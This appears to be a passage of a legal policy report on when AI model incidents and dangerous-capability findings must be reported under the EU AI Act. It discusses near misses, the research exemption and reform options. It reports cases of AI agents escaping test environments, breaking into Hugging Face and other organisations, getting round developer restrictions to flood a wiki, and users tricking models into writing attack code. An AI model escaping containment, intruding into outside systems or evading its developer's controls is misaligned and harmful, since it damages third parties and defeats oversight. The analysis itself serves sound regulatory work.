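Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch's article for the doubts about the four harms, so the two positions may differ less than they appear to. They are compatible if the duty to report comes from the Commission's guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and not from the four harms. On that basis, the Hugging Face incident was reportable because it involved a break-in, and an equally worrying event without one might not be.

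The argument has two weak points. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice might reject their addition of breaches. Their wording also fits the case poorly, because it refers to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and Hugging Face's servers are neither the model nor its infrastructure. A regulator could answer that the models' escape from the test environment was already a failure of the security around them, and that the Code's five-day deadline for breaches expressly mentions cyberattacks. Both answers are reasonable, but a company facing a fine would contest them.

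If the threshold is a break-in, the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's model, which got into three organisations without permission. Whether the RubyGems episode counts would depend on whose account is correct. Retrieving public information is not a breach, and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is at most an attempted one. The wiki case would be the hardest to include, because anyone may edit the wiki. The agents needed no break-in to post there, even if they got round restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them. An event like this, in which thousands of agents act against their developer's wishes for two months without stealing or breaking anything, could go unreported in future.

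Reporting thresholds in US state laws have raised similar difficulties. GovAI reports that Californian officials decided the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. New York and Illinois have passed laws with essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta believe that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met it. These state laws define incidents differently from the EU AI Act, so they are no guide to Article 3(49).

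### The exemption for research and testing

At least three of the four events raise a further difficulty because they involved models under test. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the model was unreleased. Küsters also reads Article 55(1)(c) as not covering unreleased models, so the reporting duty would not have applied even without the exemption.

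The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was "a released product, available in Europe". An exemption for activity before release cannot cover a test of a model that customers are already using. OpenAI would answer that the other model, an internal research model that was never released, did most of the damage. TNW notes that the company named that model as chiefly responsible. The outcome might then depend on whether the unreleased model would have broken in without any help. If so, it is hard to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol led to the harm. If the two models depended on each other, the exemption gives OpenAI much less protection.

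Other replies concern the exemption's purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts the experiment but not an intrusion into another company's systems, because the intrusion is no longer part of the experiment. The unnamed Commission official who spoke to Euronews took a similar view, saying that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market.

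The text gives this view some support. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Lawmakers were thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, so the wording doesn't fit an accident neatly, but it does tie the exemption to the laboratory. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) identifies another limit on the exemption: researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may come under the Act, despite its stated commitment not to interfere with science. Recital 115 also supports this view, because it requires a report if "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and most development happens before release.

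The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. The statement does not cover incident reports, but signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to report serious incidents over the same period.

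If the Commission's position is taken literally, Article 2(8) has almost no effect for the most advanced models, and courts dislike interpretations that leave a provision without effect. An alternative interpretation is that a provider's duties cover a model's whole history once the model is released, while a research model that never reaches the market stays exempt. But that would exempt the model that OpenAI said was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

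Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market. He compares the problem with EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. The question for AI is whether a company should only have to say that it never wanted its model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent that.

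Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes that the Commission already has the legal powers but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. His view is informed, but a negotiator's later view of a law does not bind the Court.

### A finding on a released model, or on its successor

The Article 2(8) exemption for activity before release does not cover the June test, because the provider had already released the model in March. The only obstacle to a duty to report the finding is that no harm has occurred.

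Suppose instead that in June the provider had been testing a successor it planned to release in the autumn. The answer then depends partly on how the provider built it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the successor is the March model with further training, the Commission would consider it already on the market, and the provider could not easily rely on Article 2(8). If it comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model, and the provider could raise Küsters' objection until release.

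Whether the successor is a further-trained version of the March model or an entirely new model, there is no serious incident as long as the test stays on the closed network. But suppose the successor escapes during the test and its attack on a hospital's computers causes a death. The provider would have to report the death if the successor were a further-trained version, but could at least argue that it didn't have to if the model were entirely new. The Commission would disagree, and few companies would want to dispute this over a death.

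A dangerous capability found in a successor may also be present in the model that customers already have. If the new model can write working attacks, the provider should ask whether the March model can do the same when tested as thoroughly, because the provider's duty to assess systemic risks already covers the March model. If it can, the provider has a capability finding on a released model, and the exemption is no longer relevant.

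### What the AI Office has asked, and what has come of it

On 24 August, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. It asked how they protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin). The Office could ask this under Article 55's rules on risk and cybersecurity without deciding whether any particular event was a serious incident.

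On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more information, which does not mean that it had found a breach of the reporting duty.

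*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission's question about numbers is understandable, since more cases had come to light by then. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. OpenAI had waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta). The question suggests that providers were not reliably reporting every such event, but that could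 mean either that they were breaking the law or that the law did not require them to report.

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine and no decision on whether any of the four events was a serious incident, and it had not publicly settled the argument about Article 2(8). In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

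### How far the June finding is from these cases

A laboratory finding that affected nobody is far below the threshold, but the disagreement among lawyers about the break-in at Hugging Face does not by itself show this. They disagree partly about whether the effects amounted to a harm listed in Article 3(49), and partly about whether the Act applies to an unreleased model in testing. The second question is easier to answer for the June finding, because the provider had already released its model.

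The comparison works on the question of harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic models got into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, and Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences. A regulator can at least argue that this was serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach. In June, the provider's model attacked copies of software on the provider's own network. There was no property damage or intrusion, so the arguments that might make the Hugging Face incident reportable do not apply. Even the wiki incident, the mildest of the confirmed events, left 18,000 unwanted messages on someone else's website.

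OpenAI's reports don't change this. A company may report an event because the law requires it, because it has signed the Code, because journalists are about to publish the story, or because it would rather not argue with its regulator. Hennis suggests a further reason in the case of the wiki: OpenAI had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of Article 3(49) would have been hard to reconcile with that. None of these motives would help a court decide what the definition means. When the Commission receives a report, it isn't accepting that the provider had to send it. Likewise, the missing RubyGems report doesn't show that no report was required.

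People outside the AI Office can also learn only a limited amount from public cases. Journalists and security researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases because the agents left traces on public websites. A capability finding on a closed network leaves no such traces, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what a provider tells the Office about it. Providers may already have reported such findings privately, whether or not they classed them as serious incidents.

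## Which findings are serious incidents, which are near misses, and which are neither?

The term "near miss" comes from the Code of Practice, which defines it as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The EU AI Act does not use the term. Signatories have not promised to report a near miss on its own, but they have promised to consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, and a near miss can become part of a later incident report. A provider therefore needs to know whether the June finding is one.

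### Two readings of "near miss"

On a narrow reading, a near miss is an event that was leading to serious harm but stopped before causing it. For example, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network but loses access when an administrator notices and disconnects the server. On a broad reading, a near miss is any situation in which a serious incident was possible, even if nobody took a step towards one. This would include a model that can write working cyberattacks and has been available to customers since March.

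The broad reading has some support. "Situation" is wider than "event", the word used to define a near miss in the NIS 2 cybersecurity directive. Recital (i) of the Code also favours interpretations that help signatories assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The rest of the chapter fits the narrow reading better. Measures 1.3 and 7.6 refer to near misses that "have occurred", a phrase used for events rather than abilities. They also list changed capabilities separately, which would be largely unnecessary if every dangerous capability were already a near miss. Measure 9.2 mentions "individual or aggregate data on near misses", so the drafters assumed that a signatory could count them.

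The words "ultimately did not" are also a problem because they imply that the outcome is known. In June it isn't, because customers still have the model and nobody has repaired the flaws. Even on the broad reading, the finding could become a near miss only after the software's makers had fixed the flaws and no one had exploited them. The category would therefore be of little use in deciding how to respond while the danger remains.

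The broad reading would also include far too much. Appendix 1 of the chapter lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that might give rise to systemic risk, including the ability to use tools and the number of users. Every frontier model has many of these at release, so every release would be a near miss. Under Measure 7.6, near misses involving a "similar model" count too, so each provider would also have to consider its competitors' releases. The Model Report already describes such risks and explains why the provider considers them acceptable, so it would make little sense to treat the same facts as a reason to update it.

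The narrow reading is therefore better, and under it the June finding is not a near miss, because nothing in the test was on its way to harming anyone. Slightly different facts could change the outcome. The test would have been a near miss if someone had mistakenly connected the test network to the internet and an attack had failed to reach a real hospital only because the hospital's server was down for maintenance. Or the provider might search its records after the test and find that a customer had used the model in April to attack a water company, whose own defences stopped the attack. The near miss would then be the April attack, not the June finding that led the provider to discover it.

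Some events are neither serious incidents nor near misses. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, concludes that OpenAI's agents caused none of the four harms when they took over the German wiki, and that only harm to property was arguable. The takeover would be a near miss only if it could realistically have caused one of those harms. Nothing published so far suggests that messages on a little-used wiki could have led to a death or anything comparable.

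### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. Its last column uses the narrow reading of "near miss".

| Case | Serious incident under Article 3(49)? | Report under Commitment 9? | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider finds the ability in a closed test in June | No | No | No |
| Outside researchers publish the same finding, and no misuse follows | No | No | No |
| A safeguard or the target's defences block a user's attempt at misuse | No | No, unless the attempt became a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if it came close to causing a listed harm |
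| Misuse disrupts critical infrastructure, and engineers restore it within a day | No, unless it also caused a listed harm | Disputed | Yes, if a listed harm was a real possibility |
| Misuse contributes to a death | Yes, if the causal link holds | Yes | No, because a serious incident occurred |
| Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models | No, on the public facts | No, on the public facts | No, on the public facts |

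### When outsiders publish the finding

Suppose a university team discovers the model's ability in August and publishes a paper about it. The paper increases the danger, because people who want to attack a hospital now know which model to try. But it isn't a serious incident, because it has injured nobody and does not "lead to" harm merely by making harm more likely. It isn't a near miss either, since nobody has attempted an attack. The provider should still notice the paper, because signatories have promised to review research papers when looking for incidents.

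Measure 3.5 may give the provider some time before publication. Under it, signatories give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. In return, evaluators who want protection from legal or technical retaliation must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by up to 30 business days. Any longer delay must be "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Unrepaired flaws in widely used software would be a good reason to ask for one. These rules concern evaluators, so a researcher who found the ability through an ordinary customer account might not be protected by them or have to wait.

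### Blocked attempts

Blocked attempts are the most typical near misses, but whether one qualifies depends largely on how far the user got. If a user asks for attack code, the model refuses and the user gives up, it is hard to argue that a serious incident could have happened. Large providers probably see many such requests, and the refusal shows that the safeguard works. If the user tricks the model into writing working attack code, and only a hospital's own defences stop the attack, a serious incident was a real possibility.

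Many attempts will fall in between, such as when an automatic monitor closes an account after the model has written half of an attack. The Code has no test for these cases. Since Measure 9.2 allows aggregate data, a provider could reasonably keep statistics on refused requests and individually investigate the cases where the user obtained something usable.

None of this requires a report to the AI Office, with the possible exception of an attempt that the hospital stops only after the attacker has entered its network. That intrusion could be a "serious cybersecurity breach", which signatories have arguably promised to report within five days even if no other harm follows, such as injury to a patient.

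### A disruption that lasts a day

Suppose a criminal uses the model to shut down a regional power grid, and engineers restore the supply within a day. This is not a serious incident under Article 3(49)(b), even though most people would call it one, because the disruption was reversible.

The provider still has to check for other harm. Someone who depended on electrical medical equipment at home may have died. The disruption may also have had permanent effects, such as the loss of essential records. An operator may need weeks to establish which data are gone, even if power returns within hours.

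It is less clear whether Commitment 9 requires a signatory to report the attack on the grid, because the scope of the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is disputed. A cautious signatory would report it, because the attack was real and affected many people. The grid's operator would probably have to notify its own authorities under NIS 2, which does not require the disruption to be irreversible. But the operator may not know that the attacker used an AI model.

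The blackout, which left a whole region without power, is also a near miss if it could have caused a death or irreversible damage. The glossary defines a near miss in relation to a serious incident, not to harm in general, so a near miss can cause real damage as long as Article 3(49) does not cover damage of that kind or degree.

### A death, and the finding that came before it

Limb (a) applies if misuse of the model contributes to a patient's death, even if the model was not the only cause. The European Commission's causation test concerns the harm "in its concrete form". This weakens the argument that the criminal would have succeeded with another tool, because a different attack on a different day might not have killed this patient. The argument would be stronger if the criminal already had working code and the model only tidied it up.

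It also doesn't matter that a customer, not the provider, misused the model. Recital 115 covers serious incidents that result from a model's development or use, and the Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors".

The provider then reports the July attack, and the deadlines run from the day it learns that its model was involved. The death does not turn the June test into a serious incident, so the provider is not late merely because it sent no incident report in June. But its report on the death has to include the June finding.

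The June finding belongs first in the chain of events, which is part of the initial report. Measure 9.2 covers events that led to the incident "directly or indirectly", so what the provider did after the June test probably counts, even if the provider would prefer to start with the criminal's request in July and argues that the test itself caused nothing. If the provider left the ability open to every customer, that decision helped to make the attack possible. If it restricted access, the report has to explain how the criminal got round the restriction. In both cases, readers need to know about the June finding to understand what the provider did.

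The finding is also relevant to the root cause analysis, which may follow later. In that analysis, the signatory describes the outputs that led to the incident, the factors that contributed to them and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". If the safeguards failed because the signatory had designed them for a much weaker model, it has to explain why the tests before the March release missed the ability. The signatory can also include earlier near misses in the report, among the patterns it found in its monitoring. If the same customer had made three unsuccessful attempts in May, the AI Office would learn of them at this point.

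### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, "have always existed". The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

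The statement describes no harm listed in Article 3(49), and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies in the United States, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, however, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The difference may matter a great deal to banks and governments, but it does not matter under Article 3(49), because both descriptions are about what might happen.

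A steep fall in bitcoin's price would be a poor example of serious harm to property. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures, and The Rupture Brief reports that its price moved around the time of the announcement, but investors would be reacting to the news. Under the European Commission's draft criteria, it matters whether owners can still use their property for its intended purpose, and holders of bitcoin can.

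The two companies were testing their models before release, so the discovery is not strictly a capability finding, a term that applies to models already on the market. The companies could also invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing, though its limits are disputed. As long as no harm has occurred, there was no serious incident, whether or not the exemption applies.

The broad reading of "near miss" also works badly for these findings. If it covered any situation in which serious harm was possible, this near miss would have begun when people first relied on the flawed mathematics, long before either model existed. The narrow reading requires an event that almost ended in serious harm, and the companies have disclosed no attack or attempted attack.

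Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography that people rely on today. A sensible risk assessment would treat the July and December findings very differently, but neither set of findings is a serious incident.

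The joint statement names only the US government as having received a report. The companies may have informed European authorities privately. Either way, if they release the models in the EU, they will have to describe the results to the AI Office, because a signatory's Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Under Measure 7.7, signatories may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. The companies have consulted American officials about what to disclose and when, but that does not by itself put them under a legal duty of secrecy.

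Both companies are adding safeguards to models already on the market so that they don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may be only a precaution, but if tests showed that a released model could find the same weaknesses, that would be a capability finding, and the company's promises about released models would apply.

### What a signatory owes instead of an incident report

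Signatories have promised to monitor their models after release, partly to learn whether a Model Report needs updating. Under Measure 3.5, for example, they might study known malware for signs that criminals are using the model, or pay outsiders who find flaws. The provider might discover the ability in June through such monitoring or its own tests. Measure 7.6 would then require it to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the finding has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

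Not every surprising test result will do that, because signatories are supposed to leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests may have missed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes, for example, a risk tier for models that can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a provider has adopted that tier. If its model could solve two-hour challenges at that rate in March and three-hour challenges in June, the provider's reasons for releasing the model probably still hold. If the June result is ten hours, the model has reached the tier. The provider assumed in its Model Report that the model was well below that level, so it has to update the report.

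Finding the ability is a reason for an update under Measure 7.6 even if the model had it all along. One of the measure's examples is a change in capabilities, which may come from further training, additional tools or more computing power. Another is having reasons to think that the original risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". The first example applies if the model has changed since March, and the second applies if the March tests were wrong. METR's sample framework similarly provides for a full reassessment if there is a change in either capabilities or the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk.

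An update requires the signatory to repeat the full process of identifying, analysing and, if necessary, reducing the model's systemic risks, except for any parts that are still appropriate. Under Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, the signatory must consider what it has learned from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses. This will not add much to the list of risks for the June finding, since cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. An unexpected ability to disrupt financial markets, however, might add a risk that the provider had not considered. If the signatory finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must take measures to make them acceptable again, which can include restricting access to the model or withdrawing it.

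The signatory may also have to review its Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks across all its models. Measure 1.3 requires a review every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the signatory isn't following it. Near misses and changed capabilities can provide such grounds. In June, the provider would need to find out why its earlier tests failed. If the Framework allowed testers to stop after an hour, the provider should change the Framework. If it required a week of testing and the testers stopped after an hour anyway, the provider needs a plan to make sure staff follow it.

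These promises have much looser deadlines than incident reports do. The signatory should complete the updated Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the reason for the update. Under Measure 7.7, it then has five business days to give the AI Office access, starting when the update is "confirmed", meaning that the update has all the necessary internal approvals. If the signatory's management takes an extra three weeks to approve the update, the five days start three weeks later, and the Office could object only that the whole process had taken unreasonably long.

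Measure 7.7 also allows a delay of up to 15 business days, but only to make it easier to release a model, so it would not obviously help a provider whose model is already on the market. Signatories also normally have to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The provider can probably install new safeguards at once and finish updating the report afterwards. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must complete the update before releasing the change if the change made the update necessary, but here the June finding made it necessary.

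In the example, the provider could do all of this properly and still be working on the update when the criminal attacks the hospital in July. The AI Office would then first learn of the June finding from the report on the patient's death.

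## What could change the answer, and what speaks for and against changing it?

Under the current rules, the AI Office might first hear of the June finding after a patient has died. Changing this might not require a new law, since the Commission, the Code's drafters, technical standards bodies and the Court of Justice could each help address it. But only Parliament and the Council can amend Article 3(49).

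### The amendment of July 2026

The European Union recently amended the AI Act but did not change the reporting duty. In Article 3, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions for smaller companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that the definition of a serious incident is the same as before. The regulation does not amend Article 55 either.

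This is weak evidence that the lawmakers were content with the harm requirement. The regulation was mainly meant to simplify the Act and postpone some of its rules, and none of the four cases that later tested the reporting duty was public when the lawmakers voted. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, but Hugging Face did not disclose the break-in to its systems until 16 July.

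One of the changes makes it slightly less likely that "serious incident" has a special meaning for models. Some companies build high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, on their own models. Under the new Article 75(1a), they report serious incidents involving many of these systems to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The Office will therefore receive reports under both Article 73 and Article 55, sometimes from the same company, and it would be awkward for it to apply the same definition differently under each.

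### What the Commission can do alone

New guidance from the European Commission is the quickest way to change the answer. The Commission consulted the public for one month on its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models and published them about two months later. It could issue guidance on Article 55(1)(c) to explain when a test counts as an incident, or how "serious harm to property" applies to software and data. It could also explain how providers can share a finding voluntarily without calling it a serious incident.

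Guidance can't lawfully turn a dangerous capability that has caused no harm into a serious incident, because the definition is in a law that Parliament and the Council adopted. The Commission can change that law only where Parliament and the Council have given it the power. The EU's amending regulation restates the list of these powers. They cover, for example, the thresholds for classifying models as posing systemic risk and some details of technical documentation, but not the definition in Article 3(49) or the reporting duty in Article 55. If the Commission fined a provider for ignoring guidance that went beyond the definition, the provider could ask the EU courts to cancel the fine.

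The Commission's procedural rules also don't require providers to report a dangerous capability that has caused no harm. The regulation described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, governs how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, not which events providers must report.

The AI Office could learn more by using its existing power to request information. It could ask every provider, say once a quarter, whether tests since release had shown any dangerous capability that the provider had previously missed. A provider that gave a misleading answer would risk a fine, even if the finding was not a serious incident. But if the Office asked in April and again in July, it could still hear of the June finding too late.

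### A revised Code, or a standard

The Code can go further than the Commission's guidance because companies can promise things that the law doesn't require. A revised Code could commit signatories to notifying the AI Office of certain capability findings within a few days. These notifications would need their own term, such as "capability notice", because the Code's glossary ties "serious incident" to the Act's definition.

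A promise to report dangerous capabilities that have caused no harm would bind only the companies that made it. Meta refused to sign the 2025 Code, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Whether or not he was right about that Code, his objection would be accurate for a measure that required these reports. Other companies might sign a revised Code except for that measure, or not sign it at all.

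Before the 2026 amendment, the Commission could give a code general validity throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. The amendment also removed that power, and the reason given in recital 41 is that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, publishes its assessment and monitors how well the code works. Even under the old power, approval could not have changed a definition in the Act.

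A harmonised standard, written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, would carry more legal weight than the Code because Article 55(2) gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity. A standard could describe how to test released models, record surprising results and decide who in the company must be told. If it also included a step for reporting dangerous capabilities that had caused no harm, a provider that skipped that step would lose the presumption but would not have broken Article 55(1)(c) by that omission alone.

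A standard could even leave the AI Office with less information. Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is available. If the Code included a promise to send capability notices and the standard did not, signatories would have less reason to keep that promise.

### A judgment

The Court of Justice could settle what Article 3(49) means, but only if someone brings a case. A provider could challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal, but the Commission is unlikely to issue its first fine over a dangerous capability that has caused no harm when it has break-ins to investigate.

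A national court might instead raise the question. In the example, the family of the patient who died in July might sue the provider and argue that it should have reported the June finding. If the outcome depended on that argument, the national judge could ask the Court of Justice to interpret Article 55(1)(c). An answer would probably take more than a year. The Court would have to interpret the existing text, and it would know that its reading might also apply to thousands of companies that make high-risk systems.

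A judgment on another event might still help. For instance, if the Court decided whether the break-in at Hugging Face was serious harm to property, providers would know more about limb (d), though they would learn little about how the Act treats a test that affected nobody.

### An amendment, and what is under way

Parliament and the Council could make the discovery of a dangerous capability reportable even when no harm has occurred, but the European Commission would have to propose the change first. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to report on the AI Office's powers and functioning by 2 August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029. The second report should include proposed amendments "where appropriate". The Commission can also propose changes before either date, because paragraph 10 requires it to do so whenever necessary, taking account of developments in technology.

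The 2026 amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature, but lawmakers faced a deadline because important rules were due to apply that August. A proposal on model incidents would have no comparable deadline unless a serious attack created one.

Rewriting Article 3(49) would be a clumsy way to require reports of dangerous capabilities, because restoring the 2021 words "might lead to" would also widen the reporting duty for high-risk systems. A separate duty in Article 55 would avoid this and could cover dangerous capabilities without classifying them as incidents.

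As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a proposal on this point, a review of the Code's incident commitment or new guidance on Article 55(1)(c). Its guidance on Article 73 is still a draft, and has probably become less urgent because the 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A study of Commitment 9 like the one the Commission published on Commitment 8, with a checklist for providers, would be useful but would have the same limits as other guidance.

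The subject is at least on the AI Office's agenda. According to Uuk, the Office presented a review of technological developments, including capabilities and incidents, to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes asks for the means to check providers' claims about their models, but not for a wider reporting duty.

### What a wider duty would achieve

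Research on incident reporting uses more precise terms than the Act. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They distinguish four stages. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, and it becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, and a harm event is one that did. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, but call hazards and situations "issues".

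In these terms, the model's ability to write attacks was a hazard before release and has been a situation since March, when customers got access. The June test only revealed that ability, so even a framework that treats near misses as incidents would not treat the finding as an incident. The finding may still warrant a report, but this suggests that a reporting duty should name such findings separately from incidents.

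The best reason for such a duty is early warning. Wei and Heim observe that capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after release and that earlier audits may not prevent every incident. The provider can restrict its own model, but it can't tell whether a competitor's model has the same ability. Before anyone is hurt, the AI Office can ask the competitor and make sure that the makers of the vulnerable software know about the flaws.

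For most products, authorities can learn from many small accidents. Relying on accidents is more dangerous for systemic risks, because the first serious one could be very large. A duty to report dangerous capabilities before they cause harm would let the AI Office learn from tests, which happen more often than disasters and do much less harm.

Supporters of a wider duty may add that it would end arguments about whether harm has occurred, such as the disputes over Hugging Face and the German wiki. But in those cases agents did something to other people's computers, and a duty to report newly found capabilities would not have covered the wiki takeover, which required no unusual skill. To deal with such events, lawmakers would need a rule on intrusions or loss of control that applies whether or not harm occurs. That may well be the more urgent reform, but it would not cover the June finding.

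### What it would cost

If a dangerous capability has harmed no one, a reporting deadline can't run from the day of the harm, and the capability often has no clear starting date either. Lawmakers can solve this drafting problem by choosing another date, such as the day the provider confirms a test result.

The number of notices also looks manageable, provided the duty is narrow. If 15 providers each sent one a month, the AI Office would receive 180 a year, and it would need staff who could understand them. Under the new Article 64(3), the Office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the annual budget. If any surprising test result required a notice, providers would send far more, and the Office might overlook an important one.

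Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete report on the June test would describe working attacks on software that nobody has repaired. A collection of such reports would be a major target for hostile intelligence services, and several bodies could hold copies, since Article 55(1)(c) provides for sharing reports with national authorities where appropriate. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, takes a more cautious approach. It requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their product once attackers are actively exploiting it, but lets them choose whether to report other flaws. For early warning, though, the AI Office could do without the attack code if it knew that the model can produce such code, how reliably it does so, and who has access to the model.

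The most serious objection to requiring reports before any harm occurs is that providers might test less. Wei and Heim write that reporting systems usually serve one of two goals, learning from events or holding companies responsible for them, and few manage both. People are less willing to volunteer information to a regulator if it may lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems, and note that the American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

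The AI Office would receive the notices and could also seek fines, so its two roles would conflict from the start. A provider can't stop testing, because Article 55(1)(a) requires state-of-the-art evaluations. But it has some choice about how hard to push a test and when to stop, so a team that has already found several flaws may decide not to look for more.

EU aviation law contains a partial remedy. It requires reports of events that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected, even when no one is hurt. In return, national authorities generally must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of only through a report. Under a similar rule for models, the Office could fine a provider for hiding the June finding, but not for an honest mistake in the March tests that it learned of only from the notice. Some people would find this too generous to very large companies, but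 without such a rule, the Office would be asking providers to look for evidence that it could use against them.

Another fair objection to a new reporting duty is that Article 55 already requires providers to assess and reduce the risk, and that signatories to the Code of Practice update their Model Reports. A new duty would therefore mostly mean that the AI Office hears from signatories sooner. It would add much more for other providers, since the Office may otherwise hear nothing from them. The objection is a good reason to keep a new duty small, but it doesn't show that the present arrangement is enough.

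On balance, the arguments favour a short, early notice of a few kinds of finding, with some protection for providers that send it, over calling those findings serious incidents. A capability notice doesn't need to identify a victim, trace a chain of events or lead to a final report on the harm. Most of the difficulties with widening the definition of "serious incident" come from trying to do these things when no harm has occurred.

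### What a workable trigger would have to specify

A recent amendment to the AI Act shows that EU law can attach consequences to a capability before anyone has misused it, although the amendment creates a ban rather than a reporting duty. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited placing on the market certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Under the amending regulation, the ban can apply to a system not intended for that purpose if its capabilities or other features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has failed to install adequate safeguards. A reporting duty based on capabilities would benefit from the same requirement that the outcome be reproducible, because a model may succeed once by luck.

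The table sketches one possible duty. The figures are only examples.

| Point to settle | Possible rule | The June finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of danger | A short list of capabilities, including cyberattack | On the list |
| Strength | The model crosses a risk tier that the provider had told the AI Office it was below | Crossed, if the provider had placed the model in a lower tier |
| Availability | The model is on the EU market | Yes, since March |
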